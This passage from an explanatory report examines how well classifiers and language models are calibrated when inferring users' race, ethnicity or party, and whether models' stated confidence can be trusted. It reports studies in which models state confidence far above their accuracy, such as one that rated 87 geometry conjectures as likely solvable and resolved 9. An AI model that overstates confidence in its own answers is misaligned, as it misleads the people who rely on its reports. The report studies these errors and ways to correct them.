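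Calibration can also be worse for minority users because the model is too simple. Suppose churchgoing is strong evidence of conservatism among users who write in English but weak evidence among those who write in Spanish. A basic logistic regression adds the same amount to the log odds for "mentions church" in either language, and if the training data is mostly English, that amount will suit English speakers. Adding Spanish examples won't help much, but using a model that lets the amount vary by language will. A sign of this problem is that the calibration gap shrinks when a more flexible model is trained on the same data.

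The church example has neither problem. Even with a million training examples and a perfect model, the chatbot's best score for people it can't tell apart would still be 0.76. Only another cue, such as the language a user writes in or the name of the church, would help it distinguish them.

Liu and colleagues tested their theory on Adult, the census dataset that O'Neill and Costello also used, and found results consistent with it. They trained a logistic regression to predict which of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The scores were close to calibrated by race, by gender and by combinations of the two. Leaving race and gender out of the features made calibration only slightly worse, presumably because the remaining features contained much of the same information. Adding training examples brought the calibration gap by race towards zero, while removing features or restricting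 the model widened it.

But the test behind "close to calibrated" was rather lenient. Liu and colleagues checked whether the subgroups' confidence intervals overlapped in each tenth of the scores. If a subgroup has 40 people in one tenth and an observed rate of 30%, its interval extends about 14 points either way, so it would overlap with the interval of any subgroup whose observed rate was within about 14 points.

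The theory is also of little use to a developer who asks a general-purpose language model for a user's party. The bound holds for any classifier, but nobody trained that model to minimize its error on this question, so there is no reason to expect the excess to be small. The argument also depends on future users resembling the training users and on the labels being right.

### Black voters in wealthy neighbourhoods

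In *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, Argyle and Barber (2024) tested a version of BISG that predicts race from surname, census tract and party. Using the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina, they compared the race it rated most likely for each voter with the race the voter had reported. The method labeled about 7% of White voters in each state as non-White, but it labeled 24.7% of non-White voters in Florida and 31.6% in North Carolina as White.

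For Black voters, the error rate rose steeply with the tract's median income. It approached 50% where the median was between $50,000 and $60,000, and was nearly 100% in the richest tracts. The error rate also rose with income for Hispanic voters, though less steeply, and stayed around 50% for Asian voters at every income. White voters showed the opposite pattern, with the most errors in the poorest tracts.

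According to Argyle and Barber, many Black and White Americans share surnames such as Johnson and Brown, so a surname often reveals little about race. BISG then relies on the racial mix of the neighbourhood and mislabels people whose race differs from that of most of their neighbours.

This finding is important, but it concerns misclassification, not calibration. Suppose 1,000 people in a rich tract have surnames that reveal nothing about race, and 60 of them are Black. BISG gives each person a score of 0.06 for "Black", which is exactly right. Its top guess for everyone is "White", so it mislabels all 60 Black residents even though its scores have no calibration error. As in the earlier 1,000-user example, selecting people by their true group makes the classifier look overconfident.

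BISG starts from each tract's racial mix, so its average score in a rich tract should be about right if its assumptions hold and the voters resemble the residents. Checking this would mean counting how many of the people in rich tracts who score about 0.06 for "Black" are Black.

We can roughly estimate the share of BISG's labels that are correct by combining Argyle and Barber's error rates with each group's share of Florida's voters. The last column shows the results.

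| Group in Florida | Members labelled correctly | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| White | 93% | 87% |
| Black | 67% | 79% |
| Hispanic | 85% | 82% |
| Asian | 53% | 57% |

The share of voters whom BISG correctly identifies is 27 percentage points lower for Black voters than for White voters, but its Black labels are correct only 9 points less often than its White labels. Even the 9-point gap may not reflect miscalibration, because BISG may have assigned lower probabilities to its Black labels. Checking this would require the voter-level scores, not just the published error rates.

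Argyle and Barber's remedy feeds BISG's scores into a second model along with other facts about voters and their neighbourhoods. They trained it on Florida and tested it on North Carolina, where the share of Black voters it missed fell from 34.1% to 27.1%. Some of the gain comes from the added facts, but they also weighted the training to favour smaller groups, which raises those groups' scores as rebalancing the data does. Consistent with this, the share of non-Black voters labelled Black rose from 5.1% to 6.5%. The model finds more Black voters, but its scores could be worse calibrated than BISG's.

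Dasanaike repeated the income comparison with language models, which can use a full name and don't have to rely on the neighbourhood. Across North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina, the link between income and the mislabelling of Black voters fell by nearly half, but there was no improvement for Hispanic voters. Hispanic voters with White-sounding names tend to live in wealthier neighbourhoods, so both name and address point to the wrong group. Low scores for "Hispanic" may be perfectly calibrated across everyone with such names and addresses, even though every Hispanic voter among them gets a low score for their actual group.

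In the same paper, Argyle and Barber found that minority women are especially hard to classify, which is a better candidate for a real calibration error. Women change their surname at marriage more often than men do, and marriages between ethnic groups vary in frequency. The same surname can therefore indicate different ethnic probabilities for a woman than for a man, but BISG normally uses one surname table for both. If the table is right for men and women combined, its probabilities will then be too high for one sex and too low for the other. Women are about half the population, so neither sex would have the nine-to-one disadvantage of the churchgoing minority.

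### New places and unreliable records

Moving a classifier to a new population can distort scores more for small groups, because their shares vary by larger factors. In Argyle and Barber's data, Hispanic voters make up 16.8% of the Florida file and 2.9% of North Carolina's, while White voters make up 64.8% and 71.2%. By the odds rule given earlier, a score of 0.5 that is right in Florida should be about 0.13 in North Carolina for "Hispanic" and about 0.57 for "White". Without correction, the Hispanic score is off by 37 percentage points and the White score by 7.

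An uncorrected Florida classifier would overestimate the number of Hispanic voters in North Carolina. Adjusting for the base rate may not remove the whole error, because Cuban Americans in Miami and Mexican Americans in Charlotte may have different names.

*How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) tests machine-learning models on states they were not trained on, using voter files from Florida, Georgia, North Carolina and part of California with more than 26 million labelled voters. The models were better than BISG at classifying individuals, but the performance of every method varied substantially between states and neighbourhoods. This is consistent with models transferring poorly between states, though some places may simply be harder to classify. Comparing two models on the same voters, one trained in the voters' state and one trained elsewhere, would be a fairer test of the cause.

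Wrong labels make confident guesses look overconfident, so if one subgroup's labels are less accurate, the classifier can appear worse calibrated for that subgroup even when it isn't. Suppose guesses scored 0.9 are correct 90% of the time in both subgroups, but 2% of the majority's labels and 10% of the minority's are wrong. The classifier will look overconfident by less than 2 percentage points for the majority and by 8 for the minority.

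Official records do have errors of this size. ONS (2021), the UK's statistics office, compared the ethnicity recorded in public services with people's answers in the 2011 Census. The two matched for 90.7% of linked hospital records, 92.4% of school records and 93.3% of records from psychological therapy, and the rates varied substantially between ethnic groups. Almost one in ten people with a stated ethnicity had more than one ethnicity on file. *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith, 2024) describes how operational concerns limit the correction of mistakes in the race and ethnicity that officials record.

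Label errors can also hide miscalibration. If a developer trains the classifier on the same faulty records, it will learn to give those minority users a score of 0.82 instead of 0.9. A test against those records will then show perfect calibration, although the score is 8 percentage points below the true rate. An evaluator who suspects this needs a new sample in which users state their own group.

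### Stereotypes that outweigh what users say

Users sometimes tell a chatbot who they are, which is information BISG lacks. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied what happens when users' interests don't fit what they say about themselves. They created 14,000 conversations from templates. In each, a user gives an introduction, which may state their age, gender, race or social class, and then asks six questions about topics such as food and hobbies. The topics are either neutral or stereotypical of some group. The researchers used probes to read the user's apparent group from the activations of three small open models.

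When users did not state their identity, the topics had a large effect on two of the models. In conversations full of stereotypically Asian items, such as miso soup, the probe on Google's Gemma 2 predicted "Asian" 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% in neutral conversations. The figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 were 24.6% and zero.

Stating an identity helped, but the probes still often predicted the wrong group. For users who called themselves White or non-binary, and for users whose interests were stereotypically Asian or Hispanic, Gemma's probe predicted the group that matched the stereotype in 56.4% to 74.2% of conversations and the group the user had named in only 23.9% to 39.3%. Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

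These guesses have no probabilities attached, so we can't plot a calibration curve from them. But once a user has said that she is White, the right score for "White" must be close to 1, and a classifier that follows the probe would be badly wrong about her. This may not be a problem for minorities in particular, since White users had their identity overridden too. The people most at risk, in any group, seem to be those whose interests are unusual for it.

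Non-binary users are a partial exception. Neplenbroek and her co-authors found no stereotypical items for them, so the topics in these conversations could only move the guess away from what non-binary users had said. Something similar might happen to any group that is too small or too little discussed for a model to associate much with it.

When users haven't stated their group, a strong stereotype makes the classifier overconfident about everyone whose messages match it. Suppose 1,000 users ask about miso soup and the classifier gives each of them a score of 0.9 for "Asian", but only 300 are Asian. The 700 people it wrongly classifies belong to other groups, including the majority.

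The size of the effect in real use is unknown. Neplenbroek and colleagues designed the conversations so that every topic pointed to the same wrong group, and real users' topics are surely more mixed. The probes may also account for part of the effect, because the researchers trained them on one-line introductions and then applied them to longer conversations. On OLMo 2, the third model, the probe's accuracy on users' stated age fell to 67% by the end of conversations with entirely neutral topics. A developer could test the mechanism on real users by recording the score just after they state their group and again ten messages later.

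The researchers could largely undo the override by pushing the activations back towards the stated group. In a system with a separate group classifier, it would be even easier to give a user's stated group priority over the group inferred from what they eat.

### Equal samples in many languages

Even if calibration is equally good everywhere, the subgroup with fewer test users will have the higher ECE, as the example of 20 and 2,000 users showed. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number from each subgroup. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares languages this way, testing eight language models on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions in each of 15 languages. It uses the token probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence, so it measures calibration on exam answers rather than on guesses about users.

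| Model | ECE in English | Average ECE in the other 14 languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Mistral | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Phi | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Aya | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Olmo3 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

LLaMA3's calibration gap between languages is too large to be due to chance. With 1,000 questions and the ten bins that Zhou and colleagues used, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.03 by chance. LLaMA3's ECE is not far above that in English but is much higher in most other languages. The gap also appeared when they had LLaMA3 write out answers to open questions and mathematics problems.

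Some of the most alarming figures are doubtful, however. Mistral's ECE rose from 0.24 in German to 0.41 in Arabic and 0.50 in Bengali, probably because of a fault in how the model gave its answers or how the test read them. Mistral answered only 4.5% of the Arabic questions and 0.1% of the Bengali ones correctly, when random guessing among four options would get 25%. Having less training text in a language would not by itself push accuracy so far below chance.

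The Bengali figures are also inconsistent with each other. Under the usual definitions, the square of the ECE can't exceed the Brier score. Zhou and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.117 for Mistral in Bengali, which would limit the ECE to 0.34. DeepSeek, Phi and Qwen2.5 also scored far below chance in one or more languages, so their averages in the table probably overstate the gap.

LLaMA3 and Aya had no such collapses, so their results are better evidence, and they don't support the simple explanation that calibration is worse where training data is scarce. Excluding English, LLaMA3's average ECE was 0.24 in the languages that the researchers class as high-resource and 0.23 in the low-resource ones. The high-resource figure for Chinese is suspect, because the reported ECE is 0.42 even though average confidence and accuracy were both about 23%. That would require extreme overconfidence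 on some predictions and extreme underconfidence on others, cancelling almost exactly. Without Chinese, the high-resource average is 0.21, still close to the low-resource average.

LLaMA3's lowest ECE outside English was in Yoruba, at 0.08. The model was right 27% of the time, barely better than guessing, but its average confidence was similarly low, at 29%. Having little data for a group makes a classifier less accurate, but it harms calibration only if the classifier's confidence doesn't fall to match.

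Zhou and colleagues compared 122 languages on a reading test and found that LLaMA3 had lower, and so better, Brier scores in languages with a larger share of web pages (correlation −0.59). But the Brier score also improves when a model answers more questions correctly, so this is weaker evidence about calibration than it first appears.

LLaMA3 was underconfident on average in languages other than English, with a mean confidence of about 34% and an accuracy of about 41%. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. This difference affects which remedy works. Applying a single correction (isotonic regression) to all languages lowered Aya's average ECE from 0.24 to 0.09, but LLaMA3's only from 0.22 to 0.20. LLaMA3 evidently needed different corrections for different languages.

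A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers read the model's confidence from layers before the last. For most languages other than English, layers shortly before the last gave better-calibrated confidence than the last one. Choosing the layers separately for each language brought LLaMA3's average ECE down to 0.06. They suggest that training focused on English had made the final layer's confidence less well calibrated in other languages. On that explanation, the shared model was fitted to its largest group of users. It didn't lack the information for the other languages, since better-calibrated confidence was available in its earlier layers.

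It is unclear how much of this applies to guesses about users. A model may be less sure of its answer to an exam question when the question is in Bengali, but a message in Bengali is very strong evidence of the writer's ethnicity. The classifier can also use the language to identify the user's subgroup, which is one of the conditions under which Liu and colleagues expect good calibration.

Equal sample sizes don't make a comparison entirely fair, because the chance error also depends on the scores. In a single bin of 200 users, a calibrated classifier would show a gap of about 0.012 if the scores were all near 0.95, and 0.028 if they were near 0.5. A classifier that is correctly less confident about minority users will therefore have a higher ECE for them. To allow for this, an evaluator can simulate a calibrated classifier with the same scores and compare each subgroup's ECE with the value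 expected from the simulation.

### How far the claim holds for guesses about users

There is at least one clear case of miscalibration against a minority in group inference. Dong and colleagues found that the scores in a commercial voter file summed to 16.3% fewer African-American voters than there actually were. The group has more than a million people, so sampling error doesn't explain the shortfall, and adding up everyone's scores avoids selecting people by their true race. The public models in the same study used much the same kind of information and got the total for African-American voters right, so the fault lay with one company's scores.

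The evidence on mislabelling is more mixed than Argyle and Barber's results for Black voters might suggest. In Dasanaike's test in Florida, where the Hispanic minority is large, BISG with first and middle names correctly identified a slightly larger share of Hispanic voters than of White voters. In North Carolina, where the Hispanic minority is small, it correctly identified 81.2% of Hispanic voters, compared with 92.9% of White voters.

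Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, found that calibration was not consistently worse for either male or female pronouns. They measured how well six language models' confidence in choosing "he" or "she" matched people's judgments of which pronoun was stereotypical. On sentences that ended with the pronoun, the calibration error was higher for male pronouns in three models and for female pronouns in the other three. The direction also changed within a model. Qwen2.5's error on those sentences was 0.05 for male pronouns and 0.16 for female pronouns, but on another set, where the pronoun came in the middle, it was 0.26 for male and 0.12 for female. Sabir and colleagues grouped cases by the pronoun the model predicted, so the result isn't an artifact of grouping them by the correct answer. However, the study measured agreement with human stereotypes, which is quite different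 from guessing a user's gender.

The claim that calibration is "usually worse" for minorities is well supported if it means that their members are more likely to get the wrong label. There is decent evidence that the confidence of small language models is less well calibrated outside English on average, with many exceptions. For the scores that a classifier gives to users, the claim is a reasonable suspicion. The arithmetic of small subgroups makes it likely wherever a cue means different things for different people and the system can't tell those people apart. But none of these studies measured, for example, the calibration of party guesses among minority and majority users in samples of equal size.

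Such a study would not be especially hard to run. With about 1,250 users from each of two subgroups, an evaluator would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between their signed errors. If the minority made up a tenth of users, a random sample would need 12,500 people to include that many, so she would have to recruit extra minority users. Unlike balancing the sample by party, this would not distort the test, as long as she draws the extra users at random from that minority and reports each subgroup separately.

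## Whether a language model's stated confidence can be trusted

A calibration study needs a probability for every user. A trained classifier produces one automatically, but a general-purpose language model often gives one only when asked. Some commercial models don't return token probabilities, so the confidence a model states in its answer may be the only estimate a developer can get. Most research on stated confidence uses questions with known answers, such as trivia and mathematics, rather than guesses about people.

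### Four ways to get a confidence

Suppose an evaluator asks a small language model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney". There are four common ways to get the model's confidence in that answer. (These figures are invented, as are any below without a named source.)

| Method | What the evaluator does | Confidence in "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Asks for a probability from 0 to 100% | 95% |
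| Stated phrase | Asks for "low", "medium" or "high" | "High" |
| Token probability | Reads the probability of "Sydney" as the next piece of text | 62% |
| Agreement | Asks ten times and counts matching answers | 8 of 10 |

The capital is Canberra, which had a token probability of 35% here. A reader can't tell from the stated 95% that there was a serious alternative. The model generates "95%" as text, just as it generated "Sydney", and nothing in that process makes the stated confidence match the 62% token probability of "Sydney".

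Agreement among repeated answers differs from the token probability partly because evaluators often sample the answers at a temperature below 1, which makes likely text even more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, which turns 62% into 76%, so 8 matching answers out of 10 is unsurprising. The word "high", like GPT-4o's 1-to-5 ratings of its guesses about party, can't be treated as a probability until someone checks it against known answers.

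Confidence taken from token probabilities depends on how researchers calculate it, although it looks more objective than stated confidence. Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question gives 31% to "A", 9% to the other valid letters combined and 60% to words such as "The". Its confidence in A is 31% if the raw probability is used and 31/40, or 78%, if the probabilities are rescaled to the valid letters. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the two definitions for five small models and found that the choice changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, the ECE was 0.891 with one definition and 0.066 with the other.

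A test can also score answers incorrectly. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for written reasoning but scored only the first character of each response, average accuracy on a science test fell from 80% to 14%, because many responses began with words such as "The" or "Let". Scoring the final answer instead recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. A similar scoring error could explain why Mistral scored far below chance in Arabic and Bengali.

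A model may also fail to state a readable confidence. With one wording of the question, Mistral-7B gave one in only 0.2% of its responses on a test of film-review sentiment. An ECE calculated from those responses alone would cover almost none of the model's answers.

### An early disagreement

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) found that stated confidence could be better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2024) compared many ways of asking for confidence and found that the stated values were systematically too high. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi et al., 2026) reports that the broad evaluations of that period also found that the wording of the prompt mattered a great deal and that no method was best everywhere.

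The two findings are compatible. If a model is right 60% of the time, a stated confidence of 80% is too high but still closer to its accuracy than a token probability of 95%.

Later results don't settle which signal to prefer. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The token probabilities had an ECE between 0.68 and 0.75, while the stated numbers had one between 0.15 and 0.36. Karmakar and Chatterjee found the reverse on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with ten options per question:

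| Model | Answers right | ECE, stated number | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 0.783 | 0.497 |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 0.707 | 0.125 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | 0.673 | 0.315 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 0.625 | 0.085 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 0.608 | 0.192 |

Stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy. Gemma's figures imply that its stated confidence averaged about 94%, though its accuracy was only slightly above the 10% expected from random guessing. On four easier tests, stated confidence was typically calibrated about as well as the token probabilities, or better.

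If small models give high confidence for almost every answer, that would explain why their calibration differs between easy and hard tests. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) drew ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics questions from three models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the numbers were concentrated at a few high values even when the answers were wrong. A model that always gives 90% is perfectly calibrated on a test where it gets 90% right, but overconfident by 65 percentage points on one where it gets 25% right.

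### Frontier models

Larger models can do very well on easy questions. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions and dropped one whose answer was disputed. DeepSeek Flash got 91% of the rest right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 92%. In this setting, discrimination (measured by the AUROC) is how well a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rather than members of a group from non-members.

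| Source of confidence | DeepSeek, ECE | DeepSeek, discrimination | Sonnet, ECE | Sonnet, discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated with the answer | 0.029 | 0.956 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Number stated in a second request | 0.133 | 0.920 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.064 | 0.765 | 0.144 | 0.790 |

In the second request, the researchers showed the model its own answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. This made DeepSeek underconfident, with an average stated probability of 78%. Agreement between repeated answers was the worst at separating correct answers from wrong ones, because the models repeated their mistakes. All three extra answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

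These figures are rough because there were so few errors, and a perfectly calibrated model could easily have an ECE of 0.03 to 0.05 on 99 questions. The stated confidences also depended on wording, and 4% to 9% of them crossed a threshold of 0.8 when Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in equivalent words.

The official answers also caused some grading errors. The researchers checked every answer marked wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. Before that correction, these answers had looked like overconfidence. The researchers didn't do the same check on answers marked right, so the corrected accuracy may be slightly too high.

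On very hard questions, frontier models can be as overconfident as small ones. Scale AI measures how well models' stated confidence is calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, using root-mean-square error rather than the ordinary ECE. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the figures from February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46% right with a calibration error of 0.50, Claude Opus 4.6 got 34% with an error of 0.46, and GPT-5 Pro got 32% with an error of 0.49.

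A model that claimed certainty about every answer would have a calibration error of 0.54 at Gemini's accuracy and 0.66 at Claude's. Gemini's actual error was close to the first figure, while Claude's was well below the second. Some of the error may come from the exam, because an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong.

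*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error in Claude Opus 4.6. The 15 models tested answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on physical reasoning, calculation, word-for-word recall of books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Claude was underconfident on all four types. The same model can therefore be badly overconfident on one set of questions and too cautious on another, so a single figure for its calibration would mean little.

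In that test, Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores of any model, both 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the model with the lowest Brier score the best calibrated, but the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. The volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% for every answer. Compared with stating the same confidence every time, the volunteer's actual confidence ratings improved the score much more than Gemini's did.

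In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidences were between 90% and 100%. In the plain version of the task, answers in that range averaged 98.5% confidence but were right 82.9% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the plain version and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

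Calibration errors on logical proofs were more moderate. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports ECEs of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. At the highest of five confidence levels, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini. In that test, a system that acted only on answers at the highest level could have relied on GPT-5.2's confidence more than its overall ECE suggests.

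### Why the stated number is too high

One proposed explanation is that a model's activations contain a good estimate of its accuracy, but the stated number barely depends on that estimate. Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the number it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

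Each probe defines a direction in activation space. The cosine between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were the same and 0 if they were perpendicular, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Activations could therefore change a lot along the accuracy direction with almost no effect on the second probe's prediction of the stated number.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are nearly perpendicular, so a low cosine alone is weak evidence. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each signal and found them about as far apart as random sets. But when they instead defined each direction by subtracting the average activations for low values from those for high values, the cosine reached 0.26. The claim that the two signals are perpendicular therefore depends partly on how their directions are defined.

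With that second definition, the cosine fell to −0.63 when the prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same response. Miao and Ungar conclude that combining the tasks makes miscalibration worse. But both models that Meyer and colleagues tested had a lower ECE when they stated their confidence along with the answer. Those models were much more capable and the questions were trivia, so the advice to separate the tasks may not apply to frontier models.

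*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) provides independent evidence that a model's stated confidence omits useful information. In Gemma 3 4B, stated confidence had a discrimination of 0.554 on trivia, barely better than chance, while a probe of the last layer reached 0.805.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They had two models with 3 billion parameters answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in their answers. They replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the right one and measured how the model's preference for high over low ratings changed. They concentrated on cases where the replacement sharply lowered that preference.

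Comparing activations before and after the replacement pointed to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. At least 80% of the ten most important components were the same across different sets of questions.

These components don't seem to detect mistakes. In one example, the model had given "architect" as the occupation of Henry Feilden, a politician. Zhao and colleagues replaced such answers with other wrong ones, such as "priest", and even with irrelevant ones, such as "board game". On average, the preference for high numbers fell about as much as it did with the right answer. The components apparently raise confidence in whatever answer the model gave. This finding covers only the cases the researchers selected. Different components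 were involved in cases where replacing the wrong answer with the right one raised confidence.

### Repairs

The simplest fix is to recalibrate the stated confidences on questions with known answers. Zhao and colleagues fitted the correction on half of their questions and tested it on the other half. Across four combinations of model and question set, the ECE ranged from 0.18 to 0.57 before Platt scaling and from 0.008 to 0.036 after it. Temperature scaling left the ECE near 0.3 on one of the hardest sets, because dividing the log odds can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below 0.5.

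Steering changes a model's activations while it is producing its confidence. Zhao and colleagues calculated how the important components' activations differed between the original and replaced answers, then subtracted a fraction of that difference. The best fraction brought the ECE to between 0.020 and 0.103 in the same four combinations, worse than Platt scaling each time. Zhao and colleagues present steering mainly as evidence that they found the right components.

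A low ECE after steering can also hide a loss of information. For Llama-3.2-3B on one set of questions, raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 improved the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Because the answers were the same at both strengths, the stronger setting must have made the confidences worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Miao and Ungar steer the model by a different amount for each question. Their method uses the accuracy probe to estimate the right confidence, then adjusts the model's activations until its stated confidence matches. On mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE from between 0.15 and 0.36 to between 0.03 and 0.11. The method averages 50 stated numbers for every question and needs access to the activations. A developer who has the probe's estimate could use it directly, so the steering seems more useful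 as a test of the theory than as a product.

Training can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. One method gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Wang and colleagues explain that this often works poorly because the model learns from the rewards for responses it tries, so it learns little about confidence levels it rarely states.

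Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question right 30% of the time. It states 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.3 in the remaining 1%. The average penalty is 0.63 for stating 0.95 and 0.21 for stating 0.3, so 0.3 is better. But training pushes the model towards a number in proportion to how often the model states it, multiplied by its advantage over the average response. For 0.3, the push is 0.01 × (0.63 − 0.21), or about 0.004. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong.

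Wang and colleagues therefore train the model on examples before they start training it with rewards. They draw 50 responses to each question and assign each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the targets are 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones, which average 0.6. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for every target value, so it gets plenty of practice stating low confidence. It learns the reasoning only from the correct responses.

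With Qwen3-8B, adding this stage lowered the ECE of the reward method above from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. It also improved calibration and discrimination for four other reward methods. Rewarding correct answers alone left the ECE above 0.3 on mathematics and raised it from 0.47 to 0.52 on other subjects.

Cacioli tried a less resource-intensive version of this training on Gemma 3 4B and preregistered the plan. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence between 5% and 95%. To avoid training on wrong answers, he kept only the questions whose most common answer was correct. The training failed, with discrimination falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy falling by 7.6 percentage points, and the plan's rules required him to stop.

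The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%. When Cacioli removed the filter, discrimination rose to 0.774. In a control with shuffled targets, discrimination stayed at chance, so practice with the format can't explain the gain. He presents the second result as exploratory because he made the change after seeing the first attempt fail. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points.

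The retrained model stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. Its 95% answers were right 77% of the time and its 5% answers were right 22% of the time, for an ECE of about 0.18. Its average confidence was nearly equal to its accuracy, so the signed error alone would have suggested excellent calibration. Replacing 95% with 77% and 5% with 22% would make the numbers usable as probabilities.

### Ranking answers and estimating probabilities

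A model's stated confidence can help in choosing between answers even when it is far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a probability for each. The researchers excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated, and the model worked on the other 87 for almost three weeks. Each solution it claimed came with a computer-checked proof.

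| Stated probability | Conjectures | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's stated probabilities add up to about 54 expected solutions, but it found 9. Its expected calibration error was 0.513, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. Part of the overconfidence may come from selection, since choosing the problems with the highest estimates tends to favor those where the estimate is too high. The study has no data on problems the model rated below 50%.

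The same probabilities were somewhat useful for ranking the conjectures. The 17 conjectures rated 75% or higher included 4 of the 9 that were solved, while 17 chosen at random would include about 2. Discrimination was 0.714, but with only nine successes the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The successes also weren't independent, since one argument resolved two related conjectures and another resolved three. The evidence that the probabilities ranked the conjectures well is therefore only suggestive, unlike the overwhelming evidence that they were too high.

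Improving a model's calibration can worsen its discrimination. When Wang and colleagues used their preparatory stage without any rewards afterwards, the ECE outside mathematics fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but discrimination also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612.

Ranking answers by stated confidence is enough to choose which ones a person should check first, but setting a threshold or predicting the number of wrong answers requires probabilities. Recalibrating on a few hundred labelled cases may be enough to turn a good ranking into usable probabilities, but it can't fix a poor ranking.

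The labelled cases must come from the task where the developer will use the correction. One of Wang and colleagues' reward-trained models was 39.1% less accurate on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A correction fitted on the easier test would leave the model very overconfident on the hard one. Meyer and colleagues also got different numbers from equivalent wordings, so a developer who changes the prompt should test the correction again.

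## Confidence and refusals when a model guesses who the user is

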